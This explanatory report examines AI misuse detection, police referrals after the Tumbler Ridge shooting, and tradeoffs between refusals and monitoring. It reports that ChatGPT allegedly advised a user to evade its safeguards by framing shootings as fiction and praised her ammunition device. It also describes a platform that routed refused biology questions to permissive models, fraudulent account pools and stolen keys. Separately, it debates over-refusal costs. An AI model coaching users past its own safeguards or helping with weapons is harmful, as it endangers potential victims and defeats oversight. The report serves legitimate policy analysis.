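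### Why most alarms about rare crimes are false

Very few users are planning an attack, so even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose 1,000 of a service's 1 billion users are planning violence, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 real cases and about 1 million innocent users, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be right. A company that banned everyone flagged, or reported them all to the police, would be wrong nearly every time.

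Suppose human reviewers then examine every flagged user, recognising 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirming 1% of the innocent ones. A team of specialists then investigates the users the reviewers confirmed, with the same accuracy.

| Stage | Real cases remaining | Innocent users remaining | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Detector | 900 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
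| Reviewers | 810 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 13 |
| Specialists | 729 | about 100 | about 7 in 8 |

Review makes an accusation far more reliable, but each stage also discards real cases, and by the end 271 of the 1,000 have been missed. Review also takes time. At five minutes per flag, a million flags would occupy more than 40 full-time reviewers for a year, and the flag for someone planning an attack next week may be near the end of the queue.

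The table is based on the assumption that reviewers don't just repeat the detector's mistakes. If they saw only the sentence it flagged, they would often be misled too. They need the rest of the conversation, and perhaps the user's earlier conversations, to judge more accurately than the detector.

The number of innocent people flagged also depends on whether the error rate applies to users or conversations. The example applies the 0.1% rate to users. If the detector instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of conversations, and the errors were independent, someone who had 100 harmless conversations would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag. Among a billion such users, the detector would flag about 95 million innocent people.

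Common offences are much easier to detect reliably. If 1% of users were running scams, the original detector would flag 9 million scammers and about 1 million innocent people, so nine in ten flags would be right. A company might reasonably let the software suspend suspected scam accounts and correct mistakes on appeal, but it would be reckless to treat every flag for violence from the same software as proof.

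### Users beyond the reach of monitoring

A person whose account is banned can usually open another. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Some attackers use other people's accounts. Companies that build on Claude identify themselves to Anthropic with a secret key, and criminals steal these keys. One French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. The hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, so the activity appeared to come from the owners.

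A ban also leaves the rest of an organisation in place. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. The centre had recruited local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They had written much of its published material themselves, so they could carry on without ChatGPT.

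A biology case from May 2026 combined several of these problems. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Anthropic still investigated, because it was worried by the subject and the military institute named in the application. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't allege that the scientists meant harm.

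The platform connected through a service with *zero data retention*, meaning the provider doesn't keep requests and answers after processing them. Companies with confidential material have good reasons to want this. A classifier can still block a request, but investigators have no history to read. Anthropic banned the accounts it could find, but the operator returned within days. Meanwhile, the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data.

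The operator had also arranged for a competitor's model to receive whatever Claude refused. After the bans, the platform began sending biology questions directly to more permissive models, and its developers wrote a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Supporters of permissive models could cite this as evidence that refusals drive people to places where nobody is watching. But with a danger of this size, losing sight of the user seems less bad than helping with the virus and relying on someone to notice in time, especially since the service kept no logs.

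Scammers and propagandists also divide their work between models, often because one model does a particular job better. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model for suggested replies, and a third model for profile pictures. Each provider saw only its own part, which is why it matters that the companies share information.

Developers cannot monitor a model that runs on the user's own machine. A consultant in Mali, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant and acknowledged that this ended the engineering help but did not affect the system. The Chinese campaigns that OpenAI uncovered also relied on local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned of them only because someone involved used ChatGPT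 to tidy up the paperwork.

Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't see the user's prompts, add a new classifier or recall the model. The user can also retrain the model to stop refusing. If a company runs the same model as an online service, it can still keep logs and close accounts.

### The cost to privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and debts, and about crimes they are considering but will never commit. To find the few who are dangerous, a company has to scan everyone's conversations and let its staff read some of them. In the invented example above, reviewers would read the conversations of a million innocent people to find 900 real cases. Users who expect this may stop asking, including some who wanted help resisting a violent impulse.

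A company that monitors its AI for misuse can end up reading messages from people who never chose its service. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. Anthropic's investigators could see what these customers had typed, including internal code and working passwords from an engineer who thought they were using Kimi.

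Governments can ask for stored conversations too. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for user content between January and June 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service of ChatGPT's size, but a company can hand over data only if it has kept it.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes the companies as struggling to balance preventing misuse with reassuring their users. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. It also says it looks for patterns of behaviour to avoid disrupting ordinary users. Google promises to use its abuse logs only to enforce its policies. Such rules protect users by restricting what employees may do with a conversation, but they don't reduce the number of innocent people whose conversations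 a stranger reads. Reducing that number would require a more accurate detector or a decision to look for fewer kinds of misuse.

Anthropic argues that AI use in advanced biology requires storing some data and checking who the user is, because a classifier can't distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project by the questions asked. This is a persuasive reason to store data from a small group of users with unusual needs, but a much weaker reason to store everyone's conversations on every topic.

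Google Cloud already varies its monitoring by model and customer. It offers a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model labelled "Cyber Permissive". Google Cloud says its staff may read flagged use of this version by customers on standard terms, but customers who have signed a master agreement are exempt by default. Google presumably knows more about customers who negotiate such contracts, but their employees can also misuse a model, and attackers steal access keys from large companies.

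Deleting logs early protects users' privacy but limits what a reviewer can notice. With 30 days of records, a reviewer can see all the questions a stalker asks over three weeks. If he spreads them over three months, the reviewer can see only the most recent ones, unless the company keeps some note of what it saw earlier.

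## When to report a user to the authorities

After banning a dangerous user, a company must decide whether to tell anyone else, unless the law requires a report. In the United States, a company that becomes aware of suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement of a child or child sex trafficking on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. But no general statute requires a company to report a user who seems to be planning a shooting. Companies set their own thresholds for reporting such users, and OpenAI now faces dozens of lawsuits over a user who fell below its threshold and later killed eight people.

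### What AI companies report to NCMEC

The duty to report covers only CSAM that a company already knows about, so a company doesn't break this law by not searching for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all search anyway. OpenAI made 947 reports in the first half of 2024, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. It made 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI attributed the 2025 increase to a greater capacity to review reports, new ways to upload images and a growing number of users.

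OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and its total includes follow-up reports in the worst cases, so these figures don't show the number of offenders. OpenAI filed more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but the two companies differ too much in size and products for that to show which has the bigger problem or detects it better.

A large number of reports can be a sign of poor detection. In 2025, Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports about images and videos it had found on the public web while screening training data for its models. When people checked the files, 99.6% proved to be false alarms, and Amazon retracted all but 4,376 of the reports. None of the reports concerned a user of Amazon's AI or gave investigators anything to act on. Yet they made up most of the 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline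 Report*. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form for different reasons.

The remaining reports were more useful, though many were incomplete. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) lists more than 145,000 reports about people using AI to alter abuse material and more than 30,000 about people trying to generate it. In another 133,000, NCMEC couldn't tell how AI was used. More than half of the reports from xAI, Invoke AI and Character Technologies (which runs the chatbot app Character.AI) didn't show where the offence had happened, compared with just over 10% for the industry as a whole. Federal agencies can still see these reports, but NCMEC can't send them to the local police force that would investigate.

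Companies can fix much of this. After Senator Chuck Grassley questioned eight of them, including Amazon and xAI, NCMEC told him that the companies had "significantly improved" their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

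On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured. That spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their relatives filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April. In September, 30 more plaintiffs sued, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new plaintiffs include students and school staff who claim psychological injury from the attack. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had withdrawn from mediation, according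 to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province also sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September, seeking compensation for its spending after the shooting and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that suggest violence.

OpenAI admits that it banned the account, that it did not alert the police, and that the second account existed. It says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet the higher internal threshold it used at the time for a referral.

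The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that management decided only to close the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. The plaintiffs also claim that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product because its design led it to accept and reinforce violent thoughts. The magazine Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. It also reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer and suggested improvements.

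Readers may soon be able to check some of this. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the chat logs to be made public on 8 December, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Corley withheld only narrow parts, mainly advice on making explosives and other weapons, but refused to withhold sexual content because ChatGPT's responses to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems are "a central issue" in the cases.

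OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, an American law. Corley replied that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act generally stops the providers it covers from disclosing users' messages, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. If it doesn't cover chatbots, AI companies have more freedom to report users to the police, and users have less protection against reports made without good reason.

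Corley's ruling decided who may read the logs, not whether OpenAI is liable. OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes a motion that describes the case as involving the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Winning on that ground would move the dispute to Canada without settling who was at fault. OpenAI is already in court there to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Brandon Sun, 2026).

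### Whether a company owes anyone a warning

OpenAI's internal threshold for reporting users doesn't determine its legal duty, as the South Korean lawyer Jung (정, 2026) argues in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column about OpenAI banning an account over gun violence without reporting it. A court has to decide whether the company's standard was as careful as the law requires.

Under the common law, people usually have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. Courts make exceptions for certain relationships, and the best-known comes from California, where the plaintiffs are suing. In 1969, a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the student, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later the student killed her.

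In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim. The duty arises when they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, they may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

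OpenAI resembles the psychologist in some ways. A user confided in its product, and it judged what it found serious enough to act on. It had a word-for-word record, which few therapists keep. But a therapist knows the patient, can ask further questions and belongs to a profession with established standards for judging danger. An OpenAI reviewer has no comparable professional standard and is reading messages from a stranger whose real name may be unknown. If a court extends the duty to chatbot companies, it will also have to explain why the duty does or doesn't cover an email provider whose software flags a threat.

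The limit to identifiable victims could also matter. A user who names a school has arguably identified the people in it, but one who fantasises about shooting strangers has not. Even if OpenAI owed a duty, the plaintiffs would still have to show that a referral would probably have prevented the deaths. In Tarasoff's case, the police heard about the danger but released the man.

Canadian law might lead to a different answer. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a man's plans to attack women, although lawyer-client privilege would normally have kept them secret. The court looked for a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. It was deciding when a professional is allowed to disclose such a risk, which is easier than deciding when disclosure is required.

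Some legislators have imposed a duty to report. Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information suggesting that someone has committed, or is likely to commit, a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. The law was written for services that store users' content, so it is uncertain how far the article covers private conversations with a chatbot. Canada has required internet services to report child sexual abuse material since 2011, but that law doesn't cover planned shootings. The order that British Columbia is seeking would apply only to OpenAI. Jung writes that no statute in South Korea requires private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime.

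### Whether looking for danger increases liability

Jung also describes how a company that uses software and human reviewers to find dangerous conversations may, paradoxically, be seen as controlling the danger and so bear more responsibility than a company that never looked. Suppose two chatbot companies each have a user who later attacks a school. The first company's files show that a reviewer read the threat and closed the case, while the second has no files because it deletes every conversation immediately. The first company is easier to sue if liability depends on what a company knew, even though it was more careful.

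Online services have faced this problem before. In 1995, a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. A court had earlier found its competitor CompuServe not liable for content it had not reviewed. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, in part so that services could moderate without that risk.

Companies have to report CSAM only if they find it, yet they still find and report huge amounts of it, which suggests that a duty based on knowledge doesn't have to discourage searching. But CSAM reporting has advantages that a reviewer lacks when deciding whether a violent fantasy is a plan. The crime is comparatively easy to define, fingerprints of known images simplify much of the searching, a single organisation receives the reports, and federal law gives companies substantial protection from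 lawsuits over their reports.

Ignorance is also a weaker defence than the paradox suggests. A court can consider what a company should have known, as it can with therapists under *Tarasoff*. OpenAI would still face the claim that GPT-4o was defective if it had never monitored the account, because that claim doesn't depend on what its reviewers saw. A company that has publicly promised to watch for violence will also struggle to explain why it stopped.

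OpenAI has promised more detection since the shooting. That is reassuring, but OpenAI is under intense public scrutiny, and a small company might quietly decide to keep no logs. The paradox is therefore a real problem for claims that a company failed to warn, but a much smaller one for its overall liability. Legislators could reduce it by requiring every large provider to have a reasonable system of review, and by protecting decisions made in good faith under that system. A company would then gain nothing by not looking, and one reviewer's mistake would not be enough to make it liable.

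### Setting the threshold

OpenAI's staff pass a case to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria, before the company decides whether the risk is imminent and credible enough for a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. In its April 2026 statement, after the shooting, OpenAI described the criteria as flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack.

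A date, a weapon the user already owns and a route into a building make a plan more credible than a general wish to hurt people, and a named target gives the police someone to protect. But a user who wants help with one part of a plan has no reason to reveal the rest, so a company that waits for all the details will miss some attackers. The flexible criteria address this, though they leave more to the judgement of individual reviewers.

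Imminence is the most awkward requirement for an AI company. Almost eight months passed between the ban on Van Rootselaar's account and the shooting, so a reviewer in June 2025 could have understood the danger correctly and still concluded that no attack was close. A therapist who is unsure can ask the patient to come back next week, but a company that bans a user can no longer see what they do unless it finds their new account. When it bans the user, it may have its last good chance to warn anyone, which is a reason to require less imminence when the rest of the evidence is strong. In *Smith v. Jones*, the Canadian court similarly accepted that a sufficiently clear and serious threat can be urgent even if it concerns some time in the future.

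A company also has to settle in advance who decides whether to report a user, as the plaintiffs' claim that managers overruled the safety team shows. Reviewers may know the conversation best, while managers have reasons to worry about publicity and about promising users privacy. A sensible rule would let trained specialists report a user on their own authority and require any manager who overrules them to give written reasons.

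Jung recommends recording the grounds for each decision, and the names of those who approved it, in a file that nobody can alter later. The file should include the conversation around the flagged message and the criteria the reviewer applied. It would help a court judge the decision by what the company knew at the time. That would protect a company that made a reasonable mistake and expose one that ignored a warning. The file is highly sensitive, so the company needs to set a date for deleting it if no harm follows.

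The referral should contain enough information for the police to act on. The reports to NCMEC that lacked a location show how easily a company can meet a duty to report without helping anyone. For a threat of violence, the police need both sides of the conversation and whatever the company knows about the user's identity and location.

### OpenAI's referrals since the shooting

OpenAI wrote in a post on 30 October 2026 that it had "made over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter. That is about two a day, compared with around 700 reports a day to NCMEC. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the post gives no earlier figure and no breakdown by place or outcome. The number therefore can't show whether OpenAI lowered its threshold after Tumbler Ridge, or how often its referrals are right.

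OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the other is about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so the referral must date from June or earlier and isn't one of the more than 200 made in the third quarter.

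If the accusation is true, OpenAI may have saved a child's life. The farmer denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that investigators received only the farmer's questions, not ChatGPT's answers. Without the answers, a court can't tell whether the farmer was pursuing a plan or ChatGPT had steered the conversation toward one.

Police rarely learn of such conversations unless the company tells them. In the second half of 2025, governments sent OpenAI only 10 emergency requests for user data, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one.

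OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months after that. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number that led to charges. The most informative figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat. OpenAI could also have outside experts reread a sample of the cases it investigated closely but did not refer. That would give some idea of how many users like Van Rootselaar still fall below the threshold.

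### The cost of reporting too readily

A rule that AI companies must call the police whenever a user is flagged as dangerous would mostly affect people who were never going to hurt anyone, since nearly all alarms about rare crimes are false. This is easy to overlook after a massacre, when it seems obvious that the company should have called. A mistaken report can send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis or put an innocent person in jail for weeks, and in a country that punishes dissent, the police may be more dangerous than the user.

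A simple calculation shows what the choice of threshold depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a user is really planning an attack, *s* the chance that a referral stops a real attack, *H* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm that a referral does to an innocent user. A referral does more good than harm when

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral, and that referring a real attacker prevents the attack 3% of the time. The company should then refer anyone with more than about a 3% chance of being a real attacker. In the earlier invented example, about 1 in 13 users who remained after the first human review was a real attacker, so the company should refer all of them, about 10,800 people, of whom 10,000 are innocent. But if so many referrals overwhelmed the police that only 0.5% of the attacks were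 prevented, the threshold for referral would rise to about 17%, and referring this group would do more harm than good.

Child abuse investigators already have to deal with careless reporting. According to The Washington Times (2026), the chat service Discord flagged pictures of adults and of animal abuse as child exploitation, and its reports often left out the location or account information.

A company can also break the law by reporting too much. Jung notes that under South Korea's privacy law, a company that voluntarily gives investigators a user's conversations may have to prove that somebody's life or safety was in urgent danger. The company could therefore face a privacy claim for reporting a user or a negligence claim for failing to do so. Frequent reports would also deter more users from seeking help with violent impulses, when a chatbot could have directed them to a doctor.

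A company has options short of calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes several that OpenAI has introduced or announced. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July 2026, when OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence, it has also alerted parents whose accounts are linked to it. A mistaken alert usually does less damage than a mistaken police referral, so OpenAI can alert parents on weaker evidence. An alert doesn't help if the parent is the intended victim, or if the teenager has opened a second account that the parent doesn't know about.

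## Matching each kind of harm to a safeguard

Companies that combine refusals, monitoring and police referrals have to decide which to rely on for each harm, because all three lead to mistakes, with different consequences. A mistaken ban may cut someone off from an account they need for work, which is more serious than a student missing an answer because of an unnecessary refusal.

### Six questions, five harms

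If the harm is complete as soon as the answer exists, a company has to stop the answer, because anything it does later is at best a remedy. If the user still has to send, publish or build something, there is more time to act. How useful that time is depends on whether anyone can undo the harm, whether a victim will find out and complain, and whether someone else, such as a bank or an editor, can still step in.

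The other two questions are about mistakes. A model can refuse accurately only if the request contains the facts that make it harmful. If it doesn't, the model can stop the harmful requests only by refusing everyone who sends a similar one. How much harm that does depends on how many of them have good reasons for asking.

The table applies the questions to five harms, including non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which covers both real and AI-generated pictures.

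| Question | Biological weapons | NCII | Fraud messages | Defamation | Planned violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm complete once the answer exists? | No, the user still needs materials and skill | Partly, though sharing makes it far worse | No, a victim still has to respond | No, someone still has to publish it | No |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Rarely, once people have copied the image | Sometimes, if a bank recovers the money | Partly, with a correction or damages | No |
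| Does a victim find out and complain? | Only after an attack | Often late or never | Often, after paying | Usually, if the claim spreads | Only if someone warns them |
| Does the request contain the decisive facts? | It shows the subject, seldom the purpose | It shows the act, not whether the person consented | Seldom | Seldom, because the claim may be true | Sometimes, but the whole record shows more |
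| How common is legitimate use? | Common in biology, rare for the most dangerous details | Rare for pictures of real people | Very common | Very common | Very common for each separate question |
| Who could still step in? | Suppliers of DNA and chemicals, police | Hosts | Email providers, banks | Editors, hosts, courts | Police, family, schools |
| Main safeguard | Refusal, with exceptions for verified professionals | Refusal | Monitoring, and defences outside the AI company | Complaints and courts | Monitoring and referral |

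A company can use more than one safeguard. A model should still refuse someone who openly asks for help robbing pensioners or attacking a school, but it has no reason to decline ordinary questions just because a stalker may also ask them.

Defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, is hard for an AI company to prevent by any method. Suppose a woman asks for a post accusing her former landlord of stealing tenants' deposits. If the accusation is true, the post is a useful warning. Neither the model nor a reviewer who reads everything else she has typed can check whether it is, because the evidence is in a lease and some bank statements. The landlord knows what happened and can complain or sue, and a court can hear both sides.

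Rules that try to stop falsehoods earlier can also restrict lawful speech. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because such broad laws could deter parody and satire. But if the model itself invents an accusation, no user has misused it and there is nobody to ban, so the developer has to fix the model.

### Whether safety belongs in the model

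In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that companies can't prevent most misuse by making the model itself safer. Whether a use is harmful depends on its context, which someone with bad intentions can leave out.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which is not given to the model. To be sure of refusing all phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, a propagandist could ask a model for an accurate news summary and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

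They would put most defences where attackers use the output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work equally well on messages written by people. Such filtering can be very effective. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it.

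Narayanan and Kapoor also think monitoring is much easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst can judge a whole account instead of a single query. They acknowledged in 2024 that there was little reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked. Companies have since published many more cases, but they still haven't published an estimate of how many they miss.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it, and they put memorised copyrighted text in the same group. They originally included non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) too, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person pictured has consented. A model can avoid making NCII only by refusing to make any intimate images, which they still think is the right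 choice for many developers.

This correction weakens the general argument, because missing context alone doesn't settle whether a model should refuse. The model lacks the decisive fact about both the intimate picture and the email, yet refusing makes sense for the picture and would be absurd for the email. When context is missing, a refusal will also affect legitimate users, so a company has to ask how many there are and what they lose. Few people need a general-purpose app to make nude pictures of real people, but millions need help with emails.

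Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right, though it leaves open how to tell where a given safeguard belongs.

### Severe harms with weak later defences

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone obtains the necessary capabilities, uses them to cause harm, and then faces a response. They generally prefer to act late in the chain, because by then people know what the model produced and what the user did with it. But they would restrict the capability itself if later measures are too weak, the possible harm is large, and there is a way to do so without losing too many good uses.

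They count refusals as restrictions, but also measures such as checking customers' identities, keeping logs, or marking a model's output so that others can trace it. They think restrictions are warranted even for phishing aimed at particular people. This conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems to, because a company can take many of these other measures without stopping the model from writing the email.

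Anderljung and Hazell's case for restriction is more persuasive for poisons. In 2021, two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally avoided toxic molecules and made it look for them instead. Within hours, the program, running on an old MacBook, had listed more than 40,000, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Nobody can prepare a defence against each one. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only as an online service, with a filter on the most toxic results and an approval process for researchers who need them. The two researchers had built their program from public data and software, so a capable group could still build its own, but fewer people would be able to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell think controls on the physical ingredients probably matter even more.

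The launch of Claude Fable 5 was a practical test of both sides' arguments about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering work to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist, and they gave this as a reason not to rely on refusal. Anthropic came close to refusing all such work when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It accepted many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic.

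Anthropic's explanation supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since even scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that the dangerous information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. According to Anthropic's assessments, Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give an attacker abilities not available elsewhere. A refusal from such a model prevents much more harm than a refusal from a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find.

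The broad block was also less disruptive because blocked questions still went to the fallback model. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months while it improved the filter, which would have left programmers and lawyers without the model too. Even after the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the fallback model, so professional biologists couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

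A refusal also protects people only until someone releases an equally capable model that lacks it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan mainly criticise government control over what companies may release, but their argument about timing also applies to refusals. They accept that limiting access to the most advanced models may help in the short run. But because models with downloadable weights are only months behind, they would rather invest in defences that work whichever AI an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking dangerous materials.

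Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. A few months of refusals help a good deal if DNA suppliers use that time to tighten their screening, and much less if nobody acts.

### Whether the threat of punishment is enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell examined a similar choice between safety rules that apply before an accident and liability, which makes the responsible party pay afterwards. Rules are more attractive if the person who causes the harm couldn't pay for it or would probably never be sued, since the threat of liability then has little effect. They are also more attractive if the regulator understands the risk better than the people taking it. Liability is more attractive if those people know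 more, and it often costs less to administer because courts get involved only after someone is hurt.

Shavell was writing about law, but his conditions are useful here if we treat the AI company as the regulator and the user as the person to deter. Someone who releases a pathogen could never compensate the victims. An attacker who expects to die at the scene won't worry about damages. People who make NCII are often anonymous, and few could pay for an injury that may affect a woman for years. In all three cases, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to deter them. Preventing an attack usually takes a warning to the police as well as a refusal.

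With defamation, by contrast, the author is often known, money and a correction can repair some of the damage, and the author and the person defamed both know more about the facts than an AI company could.

Fraud is harder to match to a safeguard. Scammers in other countries rarely face lawsuits, so it is better to prevent the crime, but the AI company often can't recognise a scam message. Someone with better information has to step in, such as a bank that sees a pensioner sending her savings to a new account. The law can encourage this. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of American cardholders' right to dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives financial institutions a reason to spend money on security.

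### A cost comparison

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful and the rest are legitimate. Refusal stops 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly declines 2% of the legitimate ones, and each wrongly declined request counts as a loss of 1 unit. Monitoring stops 50% of the harmful uses in time and wrongly sanctions 0.01% of the legitimate ones. Each wrongful sanction counts as a loss of 50 units, because a banned user loses much more than one answer. *H* is the loss from one completed harm, in the same units.

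| | Refusal | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Completed harms | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests affected | 19,998 | about 100 |
| Cost of those mistakes | 19,998 | about 5,000 |
| Total cost | 10*H* + 19,998 | 50*H* + 5,000 |

Refusal is better when its total cost is lower:

10*H* + 19,998 < 50*H* + 5,000

14,998 < 40*H*

*H* > about 375

Refusal prevents 40 more harms than monitoring, but its mistakes add a burden equal to about 15,000 more needless refusals, or 375 for each extra harm prevented. If a needless refusal wastes two minutes of someone's time, 375 of them waste twelve and a half hours. A fake nude of a real person is surely worse than losing that much time, but the average scam email may not be, since most recipients ignore it.

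The threshold depends heavily on how rare the harm is. With 10 harmful requests in a million instead of 100, refusal would prevent only four more harms than monitoring but make almost as many mistakes as before, so *H* would have to exceed about 3,750. If harmful requests stayed at 100 in a million but the model wrongly declined only 1% of legitimate requests, the threshold would fall to about 125.

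Anderljung and Hazell have a formula for judging a single safeguard, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies four ratios:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on each misuse caught ÷ effect on each use caught)

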